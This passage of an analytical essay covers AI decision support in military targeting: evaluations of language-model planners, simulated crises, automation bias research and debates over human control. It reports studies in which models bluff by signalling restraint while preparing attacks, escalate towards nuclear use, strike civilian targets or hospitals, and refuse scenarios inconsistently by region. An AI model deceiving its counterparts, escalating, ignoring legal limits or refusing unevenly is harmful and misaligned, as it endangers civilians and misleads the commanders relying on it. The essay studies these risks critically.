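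Wording can also make weak evidence look strong. "Imagery and human sources indicate that the warehouse stores rockets" could describe one photograph and one untested informer, but most readers would assume there was more evidence. A language model can write equally fluent prose from one report or thirty. The start of a summary also affects how readers interpret the rest: the queue looks like cover for the enemy if the building is first called a rocket-supply site, while the lorries look like deliveries if it is first called a food distribution point.

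The March and May reports support different conclusions, and a summary can hide the conflict by following one report and omitting the other. This may be the most harmful change, because the conflict was the officer's best reason to send a drone for another look.

Human analysts make all these mistakes too. Unlike the databases described in the previous section, which may have no field for recording doubt, a language model can write "possible" or "untested". An officer can also instruct it to list every report that disagrees with its conclusion. The model can do this in seconds for every file, while a tired analyst might skip it.

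### From an assessment to a ranked list of plans

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how a military staff draws up plans and where software could help. The staff analyses its mission, develops several courses of action, tests them by playing out what might happen, and selects one. Meanwhile, it studies the battlefield and the enemy's capabilities to estimate what the enemy will probably do. In the proposed design, a language model would interpret the operational plan, and models that handle images and other data would help assess the battlefield.

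Every course of action depends on the estimate of the enemy, so a mistake in that estimate can undermine all of them. If the staff wrongly believes that the rocket crews resupply at night, three plans for a night attack all share that error, even though they appear to offer a choice. Using software to produce 30 plans from the same estimate does not correct the error.

The American armed forces are already buying such tools. CSIS notes that Palantir's documentation lists generative AI and AI-enabled planning among Maven's baseline capabilities. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft that uses language models to draft operation plans and simulate how they would unfold. The Pentagon planned to deploy it first with its Indo-Pacific and European commands.

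Ranking plans requires judgment as well as prediction. In an invented example, software scores three plans for the warehouse from 0 to 10 on how soon they would stop the rockets, how safe they are for civilians and how safe they are for the aircrew. It then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. One column of totals gives half the weight to speed, and the other gives half to civilian safety. In both columns, the remaining two criteria get a quarter each.

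| Plan | Speed | Civilian safety | Crew safety | Total, speed first | Total, civilians first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the warehouse tonight | 9 | 3 | 7 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Watch for a day, then decide | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Attack the lorries on the open road | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5.75 | 6.0 |

Both rankings use the same predictions, but changing the weights moves the bombing from first place to last. When a program shows its weights, the commander can at least check and change them. A language model asked only to "rank these plans" will also produce a ranking, but without instructions on how to weigh a pilot's life against a civilian's. It can list weights if asked, but they may not be what produced the ranking. It is safer for the commander to set the weights and for ordinary software to calculate the ranking.

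### Intelligence products without a human author

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite images and maps for the American government. In June 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that some of its products already reached readers without any human involvement. According to Freedberg (2025), the agency marks each one with a border containing the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know when a product was machine-generated so that they could ask further questions.

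The label also shows whether software extracted the information from an image or only sent the product out. The agency generates these details automatically for each product, which makes the label a useful record of provenance as long as it stays attached. If a staff officer copies a sentence from the product into a briefing, the label is lost unless the system has been designed to carry it over.

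In September 2025 Whitworth went further, saying that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders fully machine-generated intelligence that used language models. Public evidence does not show whether the agency met that date. *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (Bredenkamp, 2026), given to Congress, describes analysts using Maven's image recognition to sort, study and distribute intelligence faster, a process that still involves people. The Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* might answer the question, but the inspector general classified the final report. The published details are basic, and include that the report made one recommendation, which is still open.

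So machine-generated products were in circulation a year before the target date, but Whitworth's remarks in June 2025 do not show that a language model wrote them. A product that marks 40 vehicles on an image and goes out automatically mostly reports what the software detected, whereas a machine-written paragraph on why the vehicles are there would be interpretation. To check that paragraph, a reader would need to look at the reports it used and the ones it left out.

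### The US Air Force's trials of human and machine plans

The best public evidence that AI can help planners comes from the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH-2 in 2025, software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone, according to *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as humans after only two weeks of development.

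Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times faster than the human staff, but some of its plans would not have worked. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force calculated that one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Two companies generated about 300 solutions per problem. If only 70% of those were valid, someone would have to find about 90 unworkable plans. The speed is useful only if checking a plan is much quicker than writing one, or if other software can do much of the checking.

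DASH-3 took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six companies and an Air Force team brought tools, and personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included planning air strikes, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley gives the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations (plausible but invented output).

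The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, described several limits to the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the human participants under stress and gave them problems outside their training. One participant was a junior airman with no experience in electronic warfare. The human participants also had to work with unclassified approximations of their usual data. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the humans partly forgot under pressure. The company that scored 97% had reformatted every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance so that its software could read them.

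The 48% therefore does not show that half of an experienced staff's plans would fail. But in war, tired people also face unfamiliar problems, and the software did far better in those conditions. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, which is a realistic account of how a staff might use it.

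The validity figure measures the share of plans that could work, but a commander carries out only one. A slow staff with two good plans and two bad ones may do as well as software with 97 good plans out of 100, provided the staff can tell which are which. A workable plan can also be a poor choice if, for example, it uses up missiles that the force will need next week. Drawing up courses of action was one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

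### Missing and contradictory intelligence

DASH gave its participants a prepared briefing, but intelligence in war has gaps and contradictions. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models cope with these. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked each model to recommend a course of action. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 on the choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops.

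They tested nine models in January and February 2026:

- three commercial models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- three large models with openly available weights: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick
- three small models that can run on a laptop: Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B

In one test, the researchers deleted some of the sentences in each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.82 with 20% of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. In another test, they replaced facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. With 40% of the facts replaced, the same model scored 0.48, a drop more than three times as large as when 40% of the sentences were missing.

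Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a human planner who lost 60% of the file would also plan worse. Without human scores, nobody can say whether people would have lost less. The models' written responses are more informative than the drop. When information was missing, the models often fell back on whatever simple measure remained, such as the number of troops on each side, instead of becoming more cautious or asking for clarification. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one arbitrarily and ignore the other. At the warehouse, a model that did this would produce a confident plan based on the March lorries and not mention the May queue.

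The test may have encouraged this behaviour. A sample prompt published by Li and colleagues requires the model to draft a detailed and novel course of action, which leaves little room to reply that the evidence is too thin. A staff could write a prompt that requires the model to list contradictions first. Another weakness is that three of the nine tested models also served as the judges. They used checklists written by military lawyers, and in a trial on 27 scenarios each matched the human experts' verdicts in 85% to 93% of cases. The rankings are therefore reasonably credible, though small differences between models mean little.

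Language models looked better in a study of a real war. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) gave leading models the public news available at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, as the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The models' training data ended before the war, so they could not have memorised the outcome. The researchers asked the models 42 verifiable questions about what would happen next, and some broader ones.

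The models often reasoned from incentives, costs and supplies rather than political rhetoric, and some predicted escalation before the fighting began. They were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politics, where they had to interpret signals from several governments and unstable leaderships. This difference suggests a division of work in which models estimate how long fuel will last and people take more care over what an enemy leader intends. At first the models tended to predict rapid containment, but they moved towards predicting a longer conflict as news came in. An analyst would want this kind of revision, which WARBENCH could not test because it gave models each scenario as a finished file.

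### Legal limits

WARBENCH also recorded how often the models' plans complied with the law of war when a scenario contained a legal constraint, such as a hospital beside a target. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. The small models complied only 31% to 38.5% of the time, and they frequently authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Forces that want to run a model on a vehicle or a laptop at the front may be unable to use a large one.

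Most violations seem to have occurred because the model failed to identify the legal constraint. Models that identified more of the relevant constraints also broke fewer of them. Five models had a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and switching it on raised their compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. A lawyer can also spot a missing constraint more easily in a written list than in a finished plan.

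How often a model refused requests was a poor guide to its legal reliability. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1%, yet Claude's answers complied with the law more often. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none refused any from the former Soviet region, although the violence was similar. A military staff relying on such a model could find that it refuses requests in one theatre that it would answer in another.

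Drinkall studied how models act when nobody asks them about law and the crisis lasts many turns. In each simulation, one model played all six imaginary nations in an air conflict over 14 turns. Each turn, every nation chose up to three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The actions included strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and on five dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and the military. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

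| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Average civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in little more than 1% of them. That is still too often for a force that must never deliberately attack civilians. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target. This estimate rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that could not be detected by asking a model each question only once.

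These results cannot be used to predict how a real headquarters would behave. No staff would offer its planners "refugee camp" as an option, and suggestions would be checked against a no-strike list and by a military lawyer before any attack. All three models are also now old. The gap between models is the more durable result. Under identical instructions, LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini-2.5. If a procurement office picks a model on price or speed, its choice may therefore also affect how often military lawyers have to intervene.

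### Escalation in simulated crises

Drinkall adapted the design from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which drew wide attention to the risk that language models might recommend escalation. In the 2024 study, language models played eight imaginary nations, each choosing among 27 actions on each of 14 simulated days. The models tested were GPT-4, an early version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), all five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. The version without training on human feedback escalated most.

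Two years later, stronger models also escalated, with more elaborate reasoning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so the models could bluff, and they did, signalling restraint while preparing to attack. All-out nuclear attacks occurred but were rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence.

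Payne's games all produced a winner, which may help to explain why no model backed down. A real government can accept a compromise that is worse for both sides than victory but far better than nuclear war. The effect of deadlines is more relevant to a military staff. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit and 75% of those with one. When it faced defeat by a deadline, it went from seeming passive to being willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a time limit but only a third of those with one. Each rate comes from fewer than ten games, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the results suggest that adding "the general needs an answer by six" to a prompt could change the advice as well as its timing.

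In all these games, the model acted as a national leader whose choices took effect immediately. In a headquarters, its output is a draft that people may correct or may come to rely on too much, a problem known as automation bias. The games also do not show whether human players would have escalated less. Payne cites one comparison, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues of a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In that study, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

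Elbaum and Panter used that sensitivity to control the model. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. At the highest temperature they tested, each nation's average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut this to 3.33. An instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut the original score by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the original score by only 8%.

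They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, since a user with no technical training can reduce the danger at no cost. The experiment supports the claim that simple instructions reduce the danger, at least in one small model. It does not show that the resulting advice was good, because the game did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A country that never escalates may fail to deter an invasion.

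The de-escalation instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. Whoever writes that instruction decides how much risk of war the model's recommendations will tend to carry, which is a matter of judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. A commander who receives a ranked list of options also needs to see the instruction and have the power to change it.

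## What human approval of a machine recommendation amounts to

The commander who receives a ranked list of plans still has to approve one, and armed forces often present that approval as the safeguard against a mistaken machine. They argue that a person decides, so human judgment is preserved. The argument rests on four premises that its supporters rarely spell out:

- The reviewer has relevant information that the machine did not supply.
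- The reviewer has enough time to use it.
- The reviewer can notice an error.
- The reviewer is free to refuse.

If one of these is false, a person still approves the strike, but the approval may do little to stop a bad one.

### Three officers and one recommendation

Suppose the software recommends bombing the warehouse tonight. It relies on the March image of lorries and the untested informer, but a food charity has since moved into the warehouse. Three imaginary officers each receive the recommendation.

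Major Allen sees only the machine's summary. He can check whether it is consistent and whether the plan follows from it, but he can't find out about the charity, because the summary leaves it out. Without the first premise, he can't satisfy the third, however much time he has.

Major Brook has half an hour and drone video from this morning that the software did not use. She sees people queuing with handcarts, rings the analyst who wrote the March report and learns how weak the evidence was, so she refuses to approve the recommendation. All four premises hold in her case, provided she can read drone video well enough to tell a food queue from soldiers unloading a lorry.

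Major Cole has the same video and the same half hour. But his headquarters logs every refusal as a delay, requires a written justification for it and ranks officers each week by their delays, while an approval takes one click. He also sees the handcarts, but they could be cover for the rockets and he does not want to defend another refusal on Friday, so he approves. Only the fourth premise is false in his case.

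In another invented example, the three officers review the same 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Allen feels he should refuse some, so he refuses ten that read oddly, which works no better than choosing at random. Brook refuses 12, of which seven are wrong and five are good targets. Cole doubts the same 12 but refuses only the four that seem most doubtful, and three of those are wrong.

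| | Refused | Errors caught | Approved | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Brook | 12 | 7 | 88 | 3 (3%) |
| Cole | 4 | 3 | 96 | 7 (7%) |

Allen refuses almost as often as Brook, but the list he approves has the same error rate as the software's. We can therefore learn little about whether a review works by counting refusals. Brook's review also rejects five good targets, which is a drawback for a force under rocket fire.

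### Bias, aversion, offloading and lost skill

Brook's results depend on how well she uses the evidence in front of her. Working with a machine can impair this in several ways, which call for different remedies.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. Brook would make an error of commission if she saw the handcarts but approved the strike anyway because the software had labelled the building a rocket store. She would make an error of omission if she never looked for civilians because the software had not flagged any.

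Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a program's advice in favour of one's own judgment, even when there is evidence that the program is more reliable. It can kill people, and Kahn and colleagues cite the case of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. The US Navy's inquiry supports only the narrower claim that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and took it for a fighter.

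Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, as Brook does if she lets software compare this morning's video with last month's. This is often sensible, but it does harm when she hands over the check that her approval is supposed to provide. Deskilling comes later, when someone who has stopped doing a task becomes worse at it. Switching off the software for a day would help tell the two apart. An officer who had only been offloading would compare the images correctly but slowly, while one who had lost the skill would make mistakes.

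Cole noticed the evidence and responded to his headquarters' incentives, so he has none of these problems, and a course on automation bias would not change his decision. Similarly, when staff follow standing procedures that call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to the senior officers responsible for those procedures.

Deferring to a machine can also be the right choice. Suppose an officer sorts aircraft into friendly and enemy correctly 77% of the time, a program does so 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the program is right 85% of the time, so the officer should usually defer to it. The officer can do better than always deferring by using information about the particular aircraft that the program lacked, such as a flight plan.

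### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Writers on automation bias often cite both cases, though they differ in how much of the decision a person made.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border tracked a British Tornado returning from a mission. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the aircraft.

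The British military's inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The crew's training had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the fullest picture of the airspace. They had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and little independent information or training to help them question what the screen showed.

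On 2 April, a Patriot system falsely reported a ballistic missile, and its interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders told the crew to bring the launchers to readiness, and that the system then fired without a further order because it was in auto-fire mode. Nobody on the crew approved that shot, so we can learn little from it about human approval.

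The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. As with civilians in the earlier base-rate problem, friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that even a low rate of misidentification could produce more false targets than real ones.

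The shootdowns can't show how common automation bias is, because nobody counted how often crews correctly dismissed a false alarm. But investigators could trace an error to a written rule, Patriot's overly broad criteria. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that investigators are losing this ability as armed forces adopt machine learning. An inquiry into a learned classifier might find no such rule to correct.

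### Testing people on aircraft recognition

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment on such advice in 2022 and published it in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden.

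In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a one-hour introduction to an AI-DSS could increase their trust in it.

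In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, while the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

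Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the study's statistical model predicted that cadets would follow its advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The model adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, so the gap is not just due to cadets being better at recognising aircraft.

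The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust matched the adviser's reliability more closely than the comparison group's did. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The description made almost no difference in the comparison group. Cadets were also more enthusiastic than that group about AI's benefits but less inclined to think it more accurate than people. These results are evidence against the assumption that soldiers will accept whatever an AI recommends.

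The evidence that cadets calibrated their trust well is weaker than the evidence that they resisted bad advice. The advice was right only about half the time, however it was described, so a participant who ignored all of it would have shown no automation bias and lost little accuracy. Overall, cadets changed their answers much less often than the public did. They also classified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing.

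Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and infer that aversion was far more common than bias. But the counts suggest that cadets often kept their first answer because it was already correct. They had 516 easy rounds with AI advice. The advice should have been correct in about 258 of these, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. Given their practice scores, most of those answers were probably correct. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

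The comparison has other limits. The two groups took the test three years apart, one before and one after ChatGPT's release, and the cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit. The design couldn't capture errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A tool that has been right for months may therefore make people more complacent than the test's advice did, since that advice was wrong half the time.

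The experiments mainly test one of the four premises, the ability to notice an error. Participants had the aircraft in front of them, as Brook has her video, and nobody punished them for disagreeing. Their situation differs from that of Allen, who has no picture to consult, and Cole, whose difficulty begins after he has noticed the problem. The experiments also don't measure how cadets will behave as officers at the end of a 12-hour shift, when the files give no clear answer and a superior is waiting. They can't settle the dispute over Lavender either. One officer described reviews of about 20 seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think the implications of that account were probably misreported.

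### What counts as meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a contested standard for how much understanding, time and authority a person must have over a use of force. Its advocates developed it mainly for autonomous weapons, but the same issue arises whenever a person approves a recommendation from an AI-DSS.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, popularised the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. It said that the people responsible for an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and the reason for suggesting the target. It also said that a person must take a positive action to start the attack, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

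In 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes added that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people must be able to exercise judgment and intervene in time.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different kind of definition in 2018, with two conditions. Under "tracking", the whole system, including its people and procedures, must respond to the relevant moral reasons and the facts of the situation. For example, if a food charity moves into a targeted building, the decision should change. Under "tracing", the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. That person could be a designer or a commander, and need not be the person who approves the recommendation.

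The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In international talks in March 2026, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The United States holds that the judgment required varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within one system. Flexibility is reasonable because a ship's crew facing an incoming missile can't have Brook's half hour.

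Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), addressed to the Senate and House armed services committees, objects that the directive does not define the phrase and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The group would judge oversight by whether a person has enough time and information for genuine judgment. The directive's status is also somewhat uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a January Pentagon memo had apparently dropped the requirement, but Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) described it in July as existing policy.

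Applied to the three officers, the standards give different answers.

| Standard | Allen (summary only) | Brook (own imagery, half an hour) | Cole (penalised for refusing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Article 36 | Fails, for lack of information about the target area | Passes | Passes |
| Roff and Moyes | Fails, for the same reason | Passes if the software is reliable and transparent enough | Unclear, as he has time to intervene but pays for doing so |
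| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails unless another stage checks the facts | Passes if she understands the software's limits | Fails, because the penalties keep the facts from changing the decision |
| US "appropriate" judgment | Depends on what the commander considers appropriate | Passes | Depends on what the commander considers appropriate |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Fails on information | Passes | Passes |

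A defender of any one standard could dispute these interpretations, for instance by arguing that Cole isn't exercising "genuine" judgment. But most of the standards specify what the reviewer must know and how much time the reviewer must have, without addressing what happens to a reviewer who rejects a recommendation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition covers Cole's problem because it applies to the headquarters as well as to Cole. It is also the hardest to apply, since an inspector would have to find out which reasons actually change decisions.

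### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They argued that AI's growing role in identifying and recommending targets leaves people less time to intervene. Their concern extended beyond weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

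The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon or a company that sells these systems, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics argue than of how American headquarters review targets.

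Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) argues that decision support can degrade the human judgment on which compliance with the law depends, because people tend to defer to software (automation bias) and can't see how it reaches its output. It also argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't legally use the lack of time to excuse inadequate precautions. On this view, a headquarters that gives its reviewers too little time remains responsible for what they miss.

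### The reply from training, doctrine and law

Defenders of current practice answer that armed forces already supply the judgment that critics find missing. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the chain of decisions leading to a strike. In his view, the test is whether commanders and operators retain appropriate human judgment. Under the doctrine described earlier, targeteers, a validation board and a military lawyer also review a target, so others can catch an error that one inattentive officer misses. The West Point results give this defense some experimental support.

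In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people with good character, experience and trained intuition can use AI systems responsibly without fully understanding them, provided they know enough about what the systems do. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy fighter but miss a reason not to attack him that a good officer would see. Wood and Rebera accept that putting a person in the loop does not ensure meaningful control, because that person might not understand the system, be unable to intervene in time or be subject to automation bias.

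Wood and Rebera think that machines lack judgment because nobody can write it down as rules. That inference is weak, since machine learning has succeeded at tasks for which nobody could write the rules. But their practical advice, to treat judgment as a finite resource, doesn't depend on it. This advice implies that a headquarters should reserve its best officers' attention for doubtful cases instead of using it on hundreds of routine approvals.

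In one example of review working well, object-recognition software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human reviewer watches the video, sees no weapon and prevents an attack. The reviewer catches the mistake because the video is available. Courage and practical wisdom would not have revealed it to a reviewer who received only the word "threat" and a score.

The same limit applies to multiple layers of review. A lawyer who reads the summary that misled Allen can apply the law correctly to the wrong facts. If a targeteer, a board and a lawyer all rely on that summary, their three approvals provide little more assurance than one. Training can help reviewers notice errors, and doctrine can protect their time to review and their right to refuse, but someone must still collect independent information and give it to them.

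H.R. 9729, a bill that three House members introduced in July 2026, would require human oversight or approval for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons. For five years, it would also require staff to verify targets against a second source not generated solely by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). The commentary welcomes the bill's aim but warns against reducing human oversight to "who clicks last".

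The second-source rule would have given Allen something to check, though perhaps not much. An old database entry typed by a person would seem to count as a second source, even if the software had used the same entry. For the check to be useful, the source would need to be current and independent as well as human. According to Axios, the bill exempts missile-defence systems, which include Patriot.

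The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* describes another bill, under which accountable commanders would retain "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". Cole formally has this discretion already, but his headquarters ranks officers by how rarely they use it. To protect his discretion, a law would also have to stop that ranking.

Congress has not established whether real American reviewers resemble Allen, Brook or Cole. *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, was asked during the war with Iran whether a person is always involved in approving strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he told NOTUS, adding that he was not looking for that level of detail.

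## From approval to strike at greater speed and scale

Once an officer approves an attack on the warehouse, the staff still has to choose a weapon and a unit to fire it, send the order, change the plan if something goes wrong, and find out what the strike did. Much of this is looking up facts and copying them between systems. Software can do that more easily than it can judge whether the warehouse still holds rockets, and Maven already does a good deal of this work.

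### Matching, ordering and assessing

CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations of Maven in which a user selects a target and the software proposes aircraft or launchers that could strike it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one and orders the attack from the same screen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that, for artillery, Maven then sends the target's details and the order to the firing unit.

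Software helps more as the number of targets grows, because the best choice for one strike may be a poor choice for the whole set. In an invented example, aircraft A can reach a rocket lorry in 10 minutes and a radar in 12. Aircraft B needs 14 minutes to reach the lorry and 40 to reach the radar. If planners send the nearest aircraft to the lorry, the radar is not hit for 40 minutes. If they swap the two, both targets are hit within 14 minutes. A person can work this out for two aircraft but not for 200. A program can search the combinations in seconds and search again when an aircraft breaks down. But if the lorry will leave in 12 minutes, it escapes under the swap, and the program will still recommend the swap unless someone has entered that deadline.

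Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can review damage reports after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes. A program that compares images can detect that a roof is gone, but a rocket store and a food store look much the same without their roofs. The assessment can therefore record a success even when the target was wrong.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project. Manson said the team building the platform had counted six points in the cycle where a person took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another a person was becoming a supervisor, but a commander still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting from 2023 and 2024 predates much of the current software.

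### Agents that offer targets unasked

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) developed with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department said that the agents do not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

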